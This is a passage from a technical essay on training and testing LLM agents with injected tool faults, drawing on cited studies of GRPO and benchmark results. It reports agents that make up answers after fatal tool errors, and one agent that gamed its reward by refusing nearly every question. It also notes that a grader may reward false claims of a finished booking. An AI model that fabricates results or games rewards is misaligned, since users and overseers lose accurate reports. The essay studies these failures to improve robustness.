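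In the rows with context, the program updated the success estimates in the prompt after each test task, using the benchmark's grading of that task. The weights stayed frozen, but the agent still adapted during the test, with feedback that a deployed agent might not get. In a separate comparison on the full set of 1,339 tasks, the starting model completed 41.6% with updating and 37.8% with fixed estimates, so most of the benefit of the context did not depend on updating.

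The advice in the context was most useful when the agent received an error message. On timeouts, the context raised completion from 12.4% to 32.5%, and training brought it to 38.1%. When a tool returned a wrong fact without an error message, the context lowered completion from 33.8% to 29.2%, whereas the trained model with context reached 39.8%.

Chen and colleagues also report that plain GRPO did not help. Under faults with the standard tools, it completed 23.0% of tasks, compared with 23.2% for the starting model. These figures cover the full set of tasks, including 937 used to train the main method. The researchers do not make clear whether plain GRPO was trained with injected faults. If it was not, the result shows only that ordinary training did not produce recovery as a by-product. Otherwise, injecting faults was not enough without the context and the staged episodes. Plain GRPO did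 not improve completion without faults either, which suggests that this run taught the model little.

The 402 test tasks were new to the trained model, but the faults came from the same injector as in training, so the gains are weak evidence of how the model would handle new types of fault.

### NoisyAgent: faults that follow the learner

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NoisyAgent, a training method that also mixes attempts with and without faults. Its faults include tool errors, truncated results and misleading data, as well as simulated users who are vague or change their minds. To compare attempts at a task, Bench2Robust computes one mean and one standard deviation for all of them, whereas NoisyAgent computes these separately for attempts with faults and attempts without.

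Suppose an agent attempts a booking four times without a fault and succeeds three times, then attempts it four times with an injected fault and succeeds once. If the developer pools all eight attempts, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure has −1. If the developer separates the two groups, the one success under the fault gets +1.73 and the three failures under it get −0.58 each. Separating the groups therefore rewards recovery from the fault more than a success without it, and penalises failure under the fault less than a failure without it.

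The difference is greater when every attempt with the fault fails. Suppose all four clean attempts succeed and all four faulty ones fail. With separate groups, every advantage is zero, so the update does nothing. If the groups are pooled, each faulty attempt gets −1, and the update makes everything the agent wrote after the fault less likely, including any sensible steps, without indicating what would have worked. NoisyAgent's published comparisons do not isolate the effect of separate normalisation, so its practical value is uncertain.

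NoisyAgent also adjusts the faults to the agent's performance, so the fault distribution D depends on θ. Training starts without faults. The program then tracks the gap between the success rates of clean and faulty attempts. Whenever the gap falls below 5 percentage points, it makes the faults more frequent or more severe and applies them to a larger share of attempts, up to half. If the success rate stays flat during such training, the agent may have stopped improving, or it may be improving as fast as the faults get harder. A small gap is also ambiguous, because an agent that fails nearly every clean attempt cannot do much worse with faults.

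Chen, Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the method on food-delivery tasks, using a model with eight billion weights. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over four test runs.

| Training | Test with faults | Test without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Faults in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
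| Mixed attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Agents trained with faults in every attempt did worse than agents trained without any, even in the test with faults. They had learned little about the task, and a similar problem affected Wu and colleagues' planner at a 10% failure rate. Most of the improvement came from keeping some attempts free of faults. The adaptive schedule added only 1.5 points in the test with faults, on one set of tasks and with one model, which is weak evidence that faults need to be adapted to the learner.

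### When the task cannot be done

Some faults make a task impossible. If every route to a confirmed booking is down, the agent should tell Bob that he has no ticket. Under a reward that counts only completed bookings, this honest report and a false claim that the booking went through both earn 0. If the fault blocks all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and GRPO reinforces neither response. If the reward comes from a grader that reads only the agent's final message, the false claim might earn more than the honest report.

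Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how trained agents behave at such dead ends. They used GRPO to train a model with seven billion weights to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools. A typical task gives a place's phone number and asks for its location, which takes one call to find the name and another to find the coordinates. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model could not answer from memory. A correct answer made up 80% of the reward and correct formatting the other 20%. In one test of impossible tasks, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. In another, the question lacked information that the agent needed.

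The agent trained with GRPO had a low refusal rate on these tasks. After a fatal error, it often acknowledged the problem, saying, for example, "It seems the tool is not available", and then made up an answer. A second agent, trained to imitate successful examples, typically gave an unsupported answer without mentioning the error. It refused in at most 0.3% of the fatal-error cases, compared with 12.2% for the model before either kind of training.

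Lv and colleagues trace the GRPO agent's behaviour to a reward based on the assumption that every problem has a solution. The expected rewards support this explanation. If a guess is right with probability p, a well-formatted answer earns 0.2 + 0.8p on average, while a refusal earns at most 0.2. Answering is therefore never worse than refusing, and on a solvable task it is usually much better. Because all the training tasks were solvable, the agent had good reason to always answer and no chance to learn when to stop. However, the starting model also failed to refuse in almost nine out of ten cases, so training may have preserved a habit of inventing answers as much as it created one.

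Adding impossible tasks to the training does not solve the problem if the reward stays the same. Bench2Robust includes such tasks but gives no credit for stopping correctly, because Chen, Nguyen and colleagues feared that this would teach the agent to give up on solvable ones. Its pooled normalisation could even discourage truthful reports. When clean attempts at the same task succeed, an attempt that reaches a dead end and reports it truthfully scores below the group's mean, so the update makes that report less likely. The share of episodes in which the agent handed the matter over rose from 23.7% to 33.3% during training, but the prompt also told the agent when to hand over, and the figure does not show whether it did so in the right episodes.

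Training on examples of refusal can directly teach an agent to refuse. Lv and colleagues added altered examples to the data for the imitation-trained agent, including some in which a tool fails fatally and the correct next step is to decline. At every stage of training they checked, the agent refused in at least 97.8% of fatal-error cases. At the end of training, its accuracy on solvable tasks with altered tools was within 10 points of its accuracy on ordinary ones, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. When they added only examples of recovering from surprising tool results, the refusal rate was 1.7%, so learning to work around a fault did not teach the agent to recognise when a fault was fatal.

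In reinforcement learning, a reward could encourage an agent to stop and honestly report when a fault has made its task impossible. The injector can record which episodes it has made impossible, so the scoring program could reward an honest stop only in those episodes. The agent would still have to judge from the failures it had seen whether another route remained.

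## What it means to overfit injected failures

An agent trained on injected timeouts may learn to handle an unresponsive service, or it may just learn the particular way the injector produces timeouts. Both raise its training score, and the difference appears only when the faults change.

Overfitting to injected failures means handling the injected faults well through features peculiar to the injection, so that the gain shrinks or reverses on other faults. To measure the gain, let θ₁ be an agent trained with injected faults, and θ₀ the same agent trained for as long on the same tasks without them. With R(θ, D) again standing for the success rate under fault distribution D, the gain is

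G(D) = R(θ₁, D) − R(θ₀, D).

The agent has overfitted if G is clearly positive for the injector's faults but much smaller or negative for other faults, and this is because the agent relies on a feature of the injection that is irrelevant to the right response. Researchers often use the untrained model as θ₀ instead. This attributes everything the agent learned about the task itself to the faults, and that learning can be a large share of the improvement. For example, NoisyAgent's model also did better under faults after training on clean attempts alone.

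Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, measured a gain that disappeared in this way, though they injected no faults. They trained models to imitate recorded successful runs, then renamed the actions in the test environments without changing the tasks or the actions' descriptions and effects. On household tasks in a text game, training raised the score of a model with four billion weights from 7.5 to 30.5, a gain of 23 points. The gain was 3.5 points when the actions were renamed with synonyms, and training lowered the score by 0.5 points when they were renamed with meaningless symbols. A model with eight billion weights gained 5 points under the original names and lost 10.5 and 14.5 points under the new ones.

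### Hard faults, weak agents and faulty graders

A lower score on new faults may only mean that the new faults are harder, so it does not by itself show overfitting. If real outages last longer than simulated ones, even a hand-written client that was never trained will do worse in them, because of ordinary distribution shift. Suppose θ₀ completes 40% of bookings under injected faults and 30% under real ones, while θ₁ completes 70% and 60%. Both agents lose 10 points under real faults, but the gain from training is 30 points in each setting, so the training carried over. If θ₁ completed only 35% under real faults, the gain there would be 5 points, and the developer would have reason to suspect overfitting.

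A smaller gain at a lower fault rate can also look like overfitting when there was less to gain. Chen and colleagues tested their trained Bench2Robust agent, with a page of advice in its prompt, against the untrained model without the advice at several fault rates. With faults in 40% of calls, the agent completed 43.8% of tasks and the untrained model 21.6%. With faults in 5% of calls, they completed 62.2% and 53.2%. The agent's lead fell from 22.2 points to 9.0, but the untrained model completed only about 64% of tasks with no faults. The agent therefore made up roughly half of the drop in completion caused by faults at the high rate and four-fifths at the low rate, which does not look like overfitting to the high rate. Because only the agent had the advice, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

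Lack of ability is a different problem. The untrained model in that study completed 21.1% of telecom support tasks without faults and 19.3% with them. Training on retail tasks did not improve its telecom results beyond noise, but faults were not its main obstacle there. Developers can learn almost nothing about how an agent handles broken tools from a task it cannot do when every tool works.

An agent can also exploit a faulty grader by earning reward for behaviour that the developer does not want even on the training tasks. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When refusing to answer earned no reward, one agent got 49.3% of the test questions right. When refusing earned 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

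The usual form of GRPO helps explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. If seven of eight attempts give wrong answers and one refuses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusal an advantage of about +2.65. A lone correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage. On questions the agent seldom answered correctly, refusing was therefore the easiest way to get a large positive update.

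Reading the agent's answers to the training questions would reveal this problem, but changing the test questions would not, because the agent refuses everywhere. With overfitting, full marks in training are correct, because Bob really does have his ticket. The behaviour goes wrong only when the faults are different.

### What an injector can hold constant

The wording of the error is probably the easiest feature to overfit. Wu and colleagues' injector for their travel planner returned the same sentence at every failure, changing only the tool's name. An agent could learn to respond well to that sentence but not to a bare error code or a reply that was cut off. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, took their faults from real tools instead. They replayed agents on nine public benchmarks, logged 177,700 tool results, and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families.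 Training on such varied errors gives an agent less opportunity to rely on one phrase.

The timing of faults within a task can be just as regular. In Kraishan's tests, each fault occurred once, and every later call worked normally. In 42.1% of cases, the fault came at the first or second step. This suits a test because the agent always has a chance to recover. But an agent trained with the same injector could learn that tools are reliable once one has failed. It would also get less practice with failures late in a task, such as when a booking is half made.

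How often each fault occurs affects what an agent should infer from an ambiguous message. Dong and colleagues draw equally from their eight families so that the agent sees enough rare errors to learn from them, but this makes those errors far more common in training than in real use. In the key-and-hammer game, the share of persistent faults in training determined how soon agents gave up on the key. An agent trained on balanced families could similarly misjudge how likely each fault is.

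Simulators also tend to include only faults that the agent can recover from. Dong and colleagues keep a task with injected faults only if they can verify that recovery is possible, so the agent never encounters a fault after which it should stop. The method of recovery may also always be the same. If searching by name solves every simulated outage, the agent gets no practice with outages that only a call to the airline can solve.

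Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with unanswerable questions instead of faults. An agent trained only on answerable questions refused 0.5% of the test questions. Making 30% of the training questions unanswerable raised refusals to 52.2% and cut accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. But when the agent had first imitated 5,000 example searches, it refused only 1.8% of questions after training on the same mixture. Adding the missing case to the training data can therefore change an agent's behavior too much or hardly at all, depending on how the agent behaves beforehand.

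### When the third call always works

Fault duration is the clearest example of how a sensible habit in training becomes a bad one in deployment. Suppose no fault in training lasts more than two consecutive calls, as with the random faults in Bench2Robust. A third call then always succeeds. Suppose also that in deployment 20% of faults are persistent, and each of the others clears on each retry with probability 0.6. Assume a failed call never reaches the airline, so a retry cannot buy a second ticket.

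A transient fault survives k retries with probability 0.4ᵏ. After k failed retries, Bayes' rule therefore gives the chance that the fault is persistent as

π(k) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4ᵏ).

The next call succeeds if the fault is transient and clears this time, which has probability 0.6 × (1 − π(k)).

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is persistent | Next call succeeds in deployment | Next call succeeds in training |
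|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48% | depends on the injector |
| 1 | 38% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 23% | never arises |
| 3 | 80% | 12% | never arises |

The third call comes after one failed retry. It always succeeded in training but succeeds only 37% of the time in deployment.

Suppose the agent could also book by another route that works 90% of the time, and that after two failed calls Bob's session leaves time for only one more action. Before training on faults, the agent takes the other route. Training then rewards it for calling a third time, because in the simulator this raises its success at that point from 90% to 100%. In deployment, the same change lowers its success from 90% to 37%. Out of every 100 real faults, 52 persist after the first retry. The other route would complete about 47 of those 52 bookings, while the third call completes about 19.

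The developer's mistake was to build a simulator in which persistence was always rewarded. A third call was the best choice there, so the learner's behavior was correct for the simulator it trained in.

Without a deadline, the harm is wasted calls. No training attempt reached a failed third call, so the training rewards give the agent no reason to stop after one. It may stop anyway, but if it continues up to a limit of ten calls, it will make 180 retries that cannot succeed on the 20 persistent faults in every hundred.

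The same injector would also mislead an engineer, though in a different way. A hand-written client that makes up to three calls passes every test under this cap, while in deployment about 33% of faults outlast its third call. The engineer becomes overconfident, but the tests have not made the client more persistent.

Chen and colleagues tested their agent with caps of one, two and three random failures in a row on the same tool. The trained agent with advice led the untrained agent without advice by 28.3, 22.2 and 19.9 points, respectively. It therefore kept a lead when runs of failures could be one call longer than in training. This is only mildly reassuring, because the total number of faults allowed per task rose along with the cap, and the advice may account for much of the lead. Even with a cap of three, the call after three random failures in a row is certain to meet no random fault.

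### Planted cues, quiet faults and moved messages

Three recent studies are relevant to whether agents rely on such features, but none trained an agent on faults. One trained agents on planted cues, so it can show that reinforcement learning creates a dependence on something irrelevant. The other two tested models that were already trained, so they can show what those models respond to, but not whether training on faults caused those responses.

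In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one type. In one, they put a tag that looked like a web-index reference before every factual question, then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the tag.

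On grade-school problems, the agent's rate of search calls rose from 0.9% without the tag to 40.1% with it. On harder problems, it rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. The tag had almost no effect on the search rate of an agent trained without any cue. Accuracy on the grade-school problems was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so a developer who looked only at final answers would probably have missed the extra searches.

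Code-like cues on the mathematics problems produced no comparable increase in needless Python calls. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed flat. The shortcut therefore appeared only for the tool the agent had learned to use well. If the same holds for faults, an agent that barely learns to recover will show little overfitting, and the risk of overfitting will grow as the agent gets better at recovering.

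The cue's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put the code-like cues on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. An error message such as "tool not available" already suggests a response, so it may resemble the stronger cues more than the weaker ones.

The effect also depended on how reliably the cue went with searching. When the cue was instead an instruction about answer format, needless searches on the harder problems rose by 21.7 points if all of its appearances in training were on search questions, by 11.7 points if 80% were, and not at all if 70% were. A developer might therefore weaken a shortcut by making the same error message call for different responses in different episodes. The 80% threshold may not carry over, since each condition had only one training run and all used the same small model.

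The six finished models in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. They noticed each type of explicit error at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though the types called for different responses. A timeout may need only a retry, for example, while a missing tool needs a new plan. Asking two of the models to check every result did not help them notice wrong values.

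Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error channel than to the content a tool returns. This fits the idea that agents learn to react to error messages, but a wrong price is also harder to spot than an explicit error message. The gap could therefore come from a lack of ability, and the study does not compare models trained with and without faults, which could help distinguish the two explanations. It does suggest that good results on explicit errors are a poor predictor of results on silent ones.

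Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, come closer to isolating a cue. They gave 13 open models the same tool failures but changed how the conversation presented them. Their inference software gives identical output for identical input, so chance cannot explain a difference in a model's responses to two presentations of the same failure.

The largest effect was on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B when it faced errors that no retry could fix. When the error stayed in the tool's reply, the model correctly stopped in 95% of cases. In another version, the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note, adding that retrying would not help and that the model should inform the user. The model then stopped in only 2% of cases. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

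The note's position made little difference for most other models. Without the two Llama models that showed the problem, the average difference was at most 0.2 points. Other changes affected more models. When an error that a retry could fix stayed in the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note that gave no advice, the same five almost always acted correctly.

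Woo and colleagues did not change any weights, so they cannot say where these preferences came from. Their results still matter for anyone who trains on faults, because an injector that always presents errors in the same way leaves the agent's response to other presentations untested. A developer who finds such a preference after fault training should also check whether the model had it before the training.

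### Changing the cue, then the fault

A developer can run a counterfactual check on a frozen checkpoint to find out whether an agent responds to the fault or to a feature of the injection. The developer first changes that feature while keeping the fault the same, then restores the feature and changes the fault.

Suppose that in every timeout Bob's agent trained on, the request never reached the airline and the message was "confirmation timed out". In the first part of the test, the tester keeps the fault the same but changes the message to "no response from server". The right response is still the same, so the agent should look up the itinerary or resend the request about as often as before. If it recovers after the old message but gives up after the new one, it has overfit to the wording.

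For the other part, the tester keeps the old message but drops the reply after the airline has issued the ticket, as in the earlier test for double bookings. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart from the message alone, so the tester should not expect its first step to change. A good agent looks up the itinerary both times, while an agent that has overfit to the message immediately resends the request both times.

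The tester can use the same approach for the duration habit, keeping the first two failures as they were in training and making the third call fail too. The agent's next action shows whether it has learned to give up on a dead service or only to keep calling.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, ran both parts of the check on tool names. In one test, they replaced the names with random identifiers and kept the descriptions, so the agent had to read what each tool did. In the other, they kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. On the second test, an agent trained for 800 steps to imitate successful runs lost 50.4 points of accuracy compared with ordinary tasks. The same model lost 29.8 points before training, so more than half of the drop was already present. An agent trained with reinforcement learning was less easily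 misled by names than the one trained by imitation, but both became worse at adapting to empty tool results during training.

Because of such existing weaknesses, the check needs a control. Suppose that before fault training, an agent looks up the itinerary after 30% of timeouts, regardless of how the message is worded. After training, it does so 90% of the time with the message used in training and 40% of the time with a new one. Training raised the rate by 60 percentage points with the training message and 10 with the new one, so 50 of the 60 points depend on the wording.

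The tester also has to choose a new cue that carries the same information as the old one. An overloaded server and a refused permission produce different error codes, and an agent should respond to them differently, so swapping one code for the other changes more than the wording. The frequency of faults is harder to test this way, because it is a property of many attempts and the tester cannot change it within one. Instead, the tester can change the share of faults that are persistent and compare the agent's retries with the best policy for the new share. An agent that cannot know the share has changed will do worse than that policy, even if it learned its training odds perfectly.

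The check finds only the features that someone thinks to vary, but it is more specific than comparing an agent's gains at several fault rates, as Chen and colleagues did with Bench2Robust. A different fault rate alters the difficulty and the cues together, so the cause of a smaller gain would be unclear.

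## Coverage of failures in code and in learners

Each of these checks changes one feature of one fault, and there are far more faults and features than a developer has time to try. Engineers judge whether they have tried enough by measuring coverage, a word they use for three different quantities.

### Three quantities called coverage

In dependability engineering, coverage is the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype to validate its fault-tolerance mechanisms. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, then explained how to estimate coverage from such experiments. If T is the time a system takes to deal with a fault, coverage is

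C(t) = the probability that T ≤ t.

Engineers inject n faults, count the number N(t) the system has handled by time t, and estimate coverage C(t) as N(t)/n. The curve levels off below 1 if the system never handles some of the faults. Recoveries that would have happened after the experiment ends count as failures, so the estimate of eventual coverage tends to be too low.

Arlat, Costes and colleagues recommend drawing faults at random from those that engineers expect in operation, because the mix of faults affects the measured coverage. Suppose a booking agent recovers from 90% of timeouts and 40% of wrong prices. Injecting the two equally often gives a coverage of 65%, but if 80% of real faults are timeouts and the rest are wrong prices, the true coverage is 80%. The success rate R(θ, D) is this coverage, with recovery defined as completing the task.

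Coverage can mean the share of possible faults that someone has tried, but software testers more often use it for the share of a program's code that the tests execute, which here is the error-handling code. Suppose the hand-written booking client has four error-handling branches, for timeouts, error codes, malformed replies and refused payments. An engineer lists 40 possible faults and injects ten, all timeouts or error codes. The engineer has tried 25% of the faults and executed 50% of the branches, but neither figure is the probability that the client will recover. If the timeout branch resends the request without checking for an existing ticket, Bob may end up with two tickets even if the tests execute every line of that branch.

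### Reasoning from a few tests to many faults

An engineer can learn a great deal about a fixed program by testing ten faults out of 40, because the code shows which faults the program handles the same way. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, point out that a fault in a service can affect the program calling it in only three ways: an explicit error, a corrupted response, or a delay that may never end. A crashed server, a cut cable and an overloaded queue all make the booking client wait ten seconds and then run the same retry code, so an engineer can test its response to all three by injecting one delay.

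Code that handles delays seldom runs and is hard to test. Alvaro and Tymon conjecture that engineers could address most fault-tolerance bugs by injecting only delays where components interact. Netflix's incident with the missing directory entries is a reason for caution, because the system had already passed a test in which the same service was unavailable in a different way.

Combinations of faults are harder to cover because their number grows exponentially. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro and colleagues, 2015) presents a prototype tool, Molly, that narrows them down by working backwards from a successful outcome.

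1. Run the program without faults and record the lineage of the correct outcome, meaning every message and computation that led to it.
2. Find a set of faults that would have broken every known route to that outcome.
3. Inject those faults and run the program again. If the outcome fails, Molly has found a bug. If the program reaches the outcome by another route, Molly adds that route to its list and returns to step 2.
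4. Stop when no permitted set of faults breaks every route.

Suppose the booking client sends its request to server A and, if no reply comes, resends it once to server B. In the first run, the booking depends on the first request arriving and on server A being up. The tool tries losing the first request. The client then resends it to server B, and the booking succeeds. To prevent the booking, faults now have to satisfy the condition

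(request 1 lost or server A down) and (request 2 lost or server B down).

If the failure model allows only one fault, nothing satisfies this condition, so the search ends after two runs. Neither run crashed server A, but the client would have handled that crash with the same code as the lost request. If the model allows two faults, four pairs of faults satisfy the condition, and each would leave Bob without a ticket. Real programs have much longer conditions. Molly passes these to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make a logical formula true.

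Molly found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems, often with about a tenth as many runs as random injection needed. For the other seven systems, it showed that no permitted combination of faults could violate the specified requirements. *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (Alvaro, 2015) limits this guarantee to given configurations and lengths of execution. The guarantee also depends on the failure model. One well-known broadcast protocol is correct if machines can crash but messages always arrive, but Molly immediately found a way to break it when the failure model also allowed messages to get lost.

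Netflix could not use Molly directly because Molly works only on programs written in a research language. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to use production traces, which record the services that helped answer each request. For example, when a customer opens the Netflix app, a cache supplies the lists of films. When the tool disabled this cache, other services compiled the lists instead. Since the request still succeeded without the cache, the tool then disabled the cache only in combination with one of those services. Trying every combination of faults for this one type of request would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The tool covered these combinations in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required more than one fault.

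This result is weaker than Molly's guarantee. The traces recorded which services took part but not the steps within them, and new versions could appear at any time. The team also could not replay a customer's request, so it treated requests that used the same services as repeats of one another. It counted a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed.

### Counting the faults an agent could meet

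The faults that an agent can meet also multiply quickly. Suppose an agent has 16 tools and makes 12 calls per task, and its injector offers nine types of fault, as the one in Bench2Robust does. That gives

9 × 16 × 12 = 1,728 single faults

and 1,728 × 1,727 / 2, or about 1.5 million, pairs. Some of these are impossible. About 124,000 of the pairs put two faults on the same call, and others require the agent to call a tool at a point where it never would, such as confirming a flight before it has searched for one. On the other hand, three durations and five wordings for each fault would turn the 1,728 single faults into 25,920.

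These numbers are far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰, but a policy has no code path that shows which of the faults are equivalent. The hand-written client runs the same retry code whether the message is "confirmation timed out" or "no response from server". A policy takes the message itself as input, so any word in it can change the probabilities of the next action. Woo and colleagues found that even presenting the same error in a different part of the conversation can reverse a model's response, though an engineer could reasonably have counted the two versions as one fault.

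A developer can still group faults by the response they call for, such as a retry or a switch to another tool. These groups are based on what the task requires, so the developer has to measure whether the policy responds alike to every fault in a group, and the result may change after the next update.

Lineage is less useful for an agent for a similar reason. The record of a successful attempt shows which tool results the agent used, and so where a fault could do harm. But the Netflix tool could stop testing the cache alone after one successful fallback because the same fallback code would run the next time. An agent that looks up the itinerary after one timeout may do so in only three of ten timeouts. The reasoning behind the Netflix tool still works for the parts of an agent system that are ordinary code, such as the surrounding program that retries a crashed model call.

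Some researchers have looked for a substitute for code coverage inside the neural network. Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. Neurons are only loosely comparable to branches of code. An engineer can usually read the purpose of an error-handling branch, but a single neuron can contribute to many behaviours, and neurons that tests have already activated can combine to produce a response that no test has shown. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage in image networks, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. Neuron coverage is therefore a poor basis for claiming that tests have covered an agent's responses to faults.

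The probability of recovery applies to a learner much better than the other two quantities do. For any given fault distribution, a frozen checkpoint has a probability of recovery that a tester can estimate by sampling, without knowing which faults the policy handles the same way.

### How an agent changes the faults it meets

A tool that the agent never calls cannot fail, so the faults that occur depend partly on the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models in three agent frameworks. In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault injector switched on, no fault occurred. In 17 of those 55, the agent called no tool and still gave an answer that the grading model rated plausible. Across all 450 runs, the task-completion score was 60% lower than without faults. Excluding those 55 runs, it was 67% lower.

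The faults were not the main reason for answers without proper tool use. Such answers occurred in 27 of the runs with faults and in 21 of an equal number of runs in which the injector changed nothing. Hardware testers face a similar problem, because an injected fault can stay dormant. Arlat, Costes and colleagues exclude experiments in which the fault stayed dormant when they measure how well a system handles errors.

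An agent can increasingly avoid a tool as it trains. Suppose an injector makes 10% of calls to a seat-map tool fail. If the agent calls the tool once in every attempt, 1,000 attempts produce about 100 faults. If it learns that it can complete most bookings without a seat map and calls the tool in only a fifth of attempts, the next 1,000 produce about 20. The agent now gets little practice with a broken seat map, even though the injector's settings are the same and the agent's score may well have risen. A developer who wants to know what the training covered therefore has to count the faults that occurred.

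An agent's own mistakes also change as it learns. Early in training, Bob's agent might send dates in the wrong format. Later it may get the dates right but leave out the passenger's name. A fixed collection of errors therefore goes out of date, which motivates the method in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*. Fission-GRPO starts with an ordinary GRPO update that rewards correct format, correct function and efficiency. A second model, trained to simulate error feedback, then adds diagnostic messages to failed attempts. The current policy makes several new attempts to recover from each of these failures, so the recovery attempts suit the learner's present weaknesses.

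On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the method raised an eight-billion-parameter model's error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. These errors are the agent's own invalid calls. The method updates the training data as those errors change, but a developer still has to inject service faults such as outages.

### The same fault under different evidence

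The agent also influences what it sees after a fault. *SSCBench* examines whether an agent saw evidence against a false tool result before it first used that result. Five models carried out retail and airline tasks in 1,191 runs with a fault. The researchers built 120 test cases and confirmed that an agent could obtain the contrary evidence in time with its normal tools in each one. All four types of fault were silent. The table counts the first run of each case with each model. The last column leaves out control cases and runs where the researchers could not tell whether the agent had relied on the false information.

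| False information | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen | Runs that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date too early | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Update reported as successful but never made | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

For the first two faults, the reply containing the false information also contained evidence that it was false. The false return date, for example, conflicted with the date of the outbound flight. These runs therefore tested whether agents use evidence they already have, and none of them did in the case of the false date.

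With the last fault, the agent had to read the reservation again to discover that the update was missing. In 44 of the 101 runs where the agent relied on the false report, it eventually saw contrary evidence, 17 times before first using the report and 27 times afterwards. In the other 57, it never saw any. The fault misled the agent in all 101 runs, but the agent relied on the report despite evidence against it in only 17, so describing all 101 that way would overstate the number almost sixfold.

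Whether the evidence appeared also depended heavily on the model. It appeared in time in all 29 of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs with this fault, but never appeared in DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30 runs. The same fault therefore tested how GPT-5.6 Luna used contrary evidence and whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would look for it. When the researchers repeated a case with the same model, 11 of the 89 groups of repeated runs contained runs that differed in when, or whether, the evidence appeared.

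The researchers made a small change to the interface by removing a cue to reread the reservation. The number of runs in which the evidence was seen in time then fell from 54 of 115 to none, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115.

The timing of the evidence also affects what counts as recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. It had done so in only three of the 17 runs where the evidence came early and the agent relied on the report anyway. An agent that corrects itself late has still acted on false information, and correcting its statement does not undo a booking or refund it has already made.

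The researchers tested these models without training them, but the result matters for training because each update can change how often an agent checks its work. Suppose an agent at first rereads the reservation in time after 20% of false confirmations, and later after 80%. The injector behaves as before, but four times as many attempts now give the agent practice using contrary evidence, and far fewer show it what happens when it doesn't check. A count of injected faults would not reflect this change, so the developer also has to record what the agent had seen when it acted.

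Automating that record is difficult. SSCBench compared several automatic methods with human reviewers on 120 of the runs. Among the runs where the agent relied on the false information, the best method found the exact step where it first did so only 51% of the time, even when given a description of the fault.

### Faults for training and faults for testing

Testers who inject more kinds of fault find more defects, and they can reuse the faults that the program handles correctly to test later versions. Trainers who inject more kinds give the learner more to learn from and fewer fixed features to exploit. But they can no longer use those kinds as held-out faults, which must be kept out of training and every decision about it.

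To cover a wide range of failures, Agent-Reflex, the training method of Dong and colleagues, draws equally from eight families of real tool errors. The researchers grouped the errors by how the returned text looks. During training, the injector replaces some true results with failures that the same tool could plausibly return.

Sorting error messages by how they look is sensible for a learner that reads them, but it cannot replace the code path for showing which faults a program handles the same way. The similarity of two errors' appearance does not reliably show whether they need the same response. A collection of error messages also omits wrong results that looked normal.

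Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues classified the failures in issue reports and code discussions from 1,774 open-source tool repositories. Wrong or malformed results without an error message made up 19.1% of the faults they selected for injection, and 91.3% of the selected faults were permanent. They warn that people are more likely to report persistent faults, so these figures do not measure how often each fault occurs in operation. Dong and colleagues' balanced families do not measure this either. A developer still needs to know these frequencies to estimate the probability of recovery in real use.

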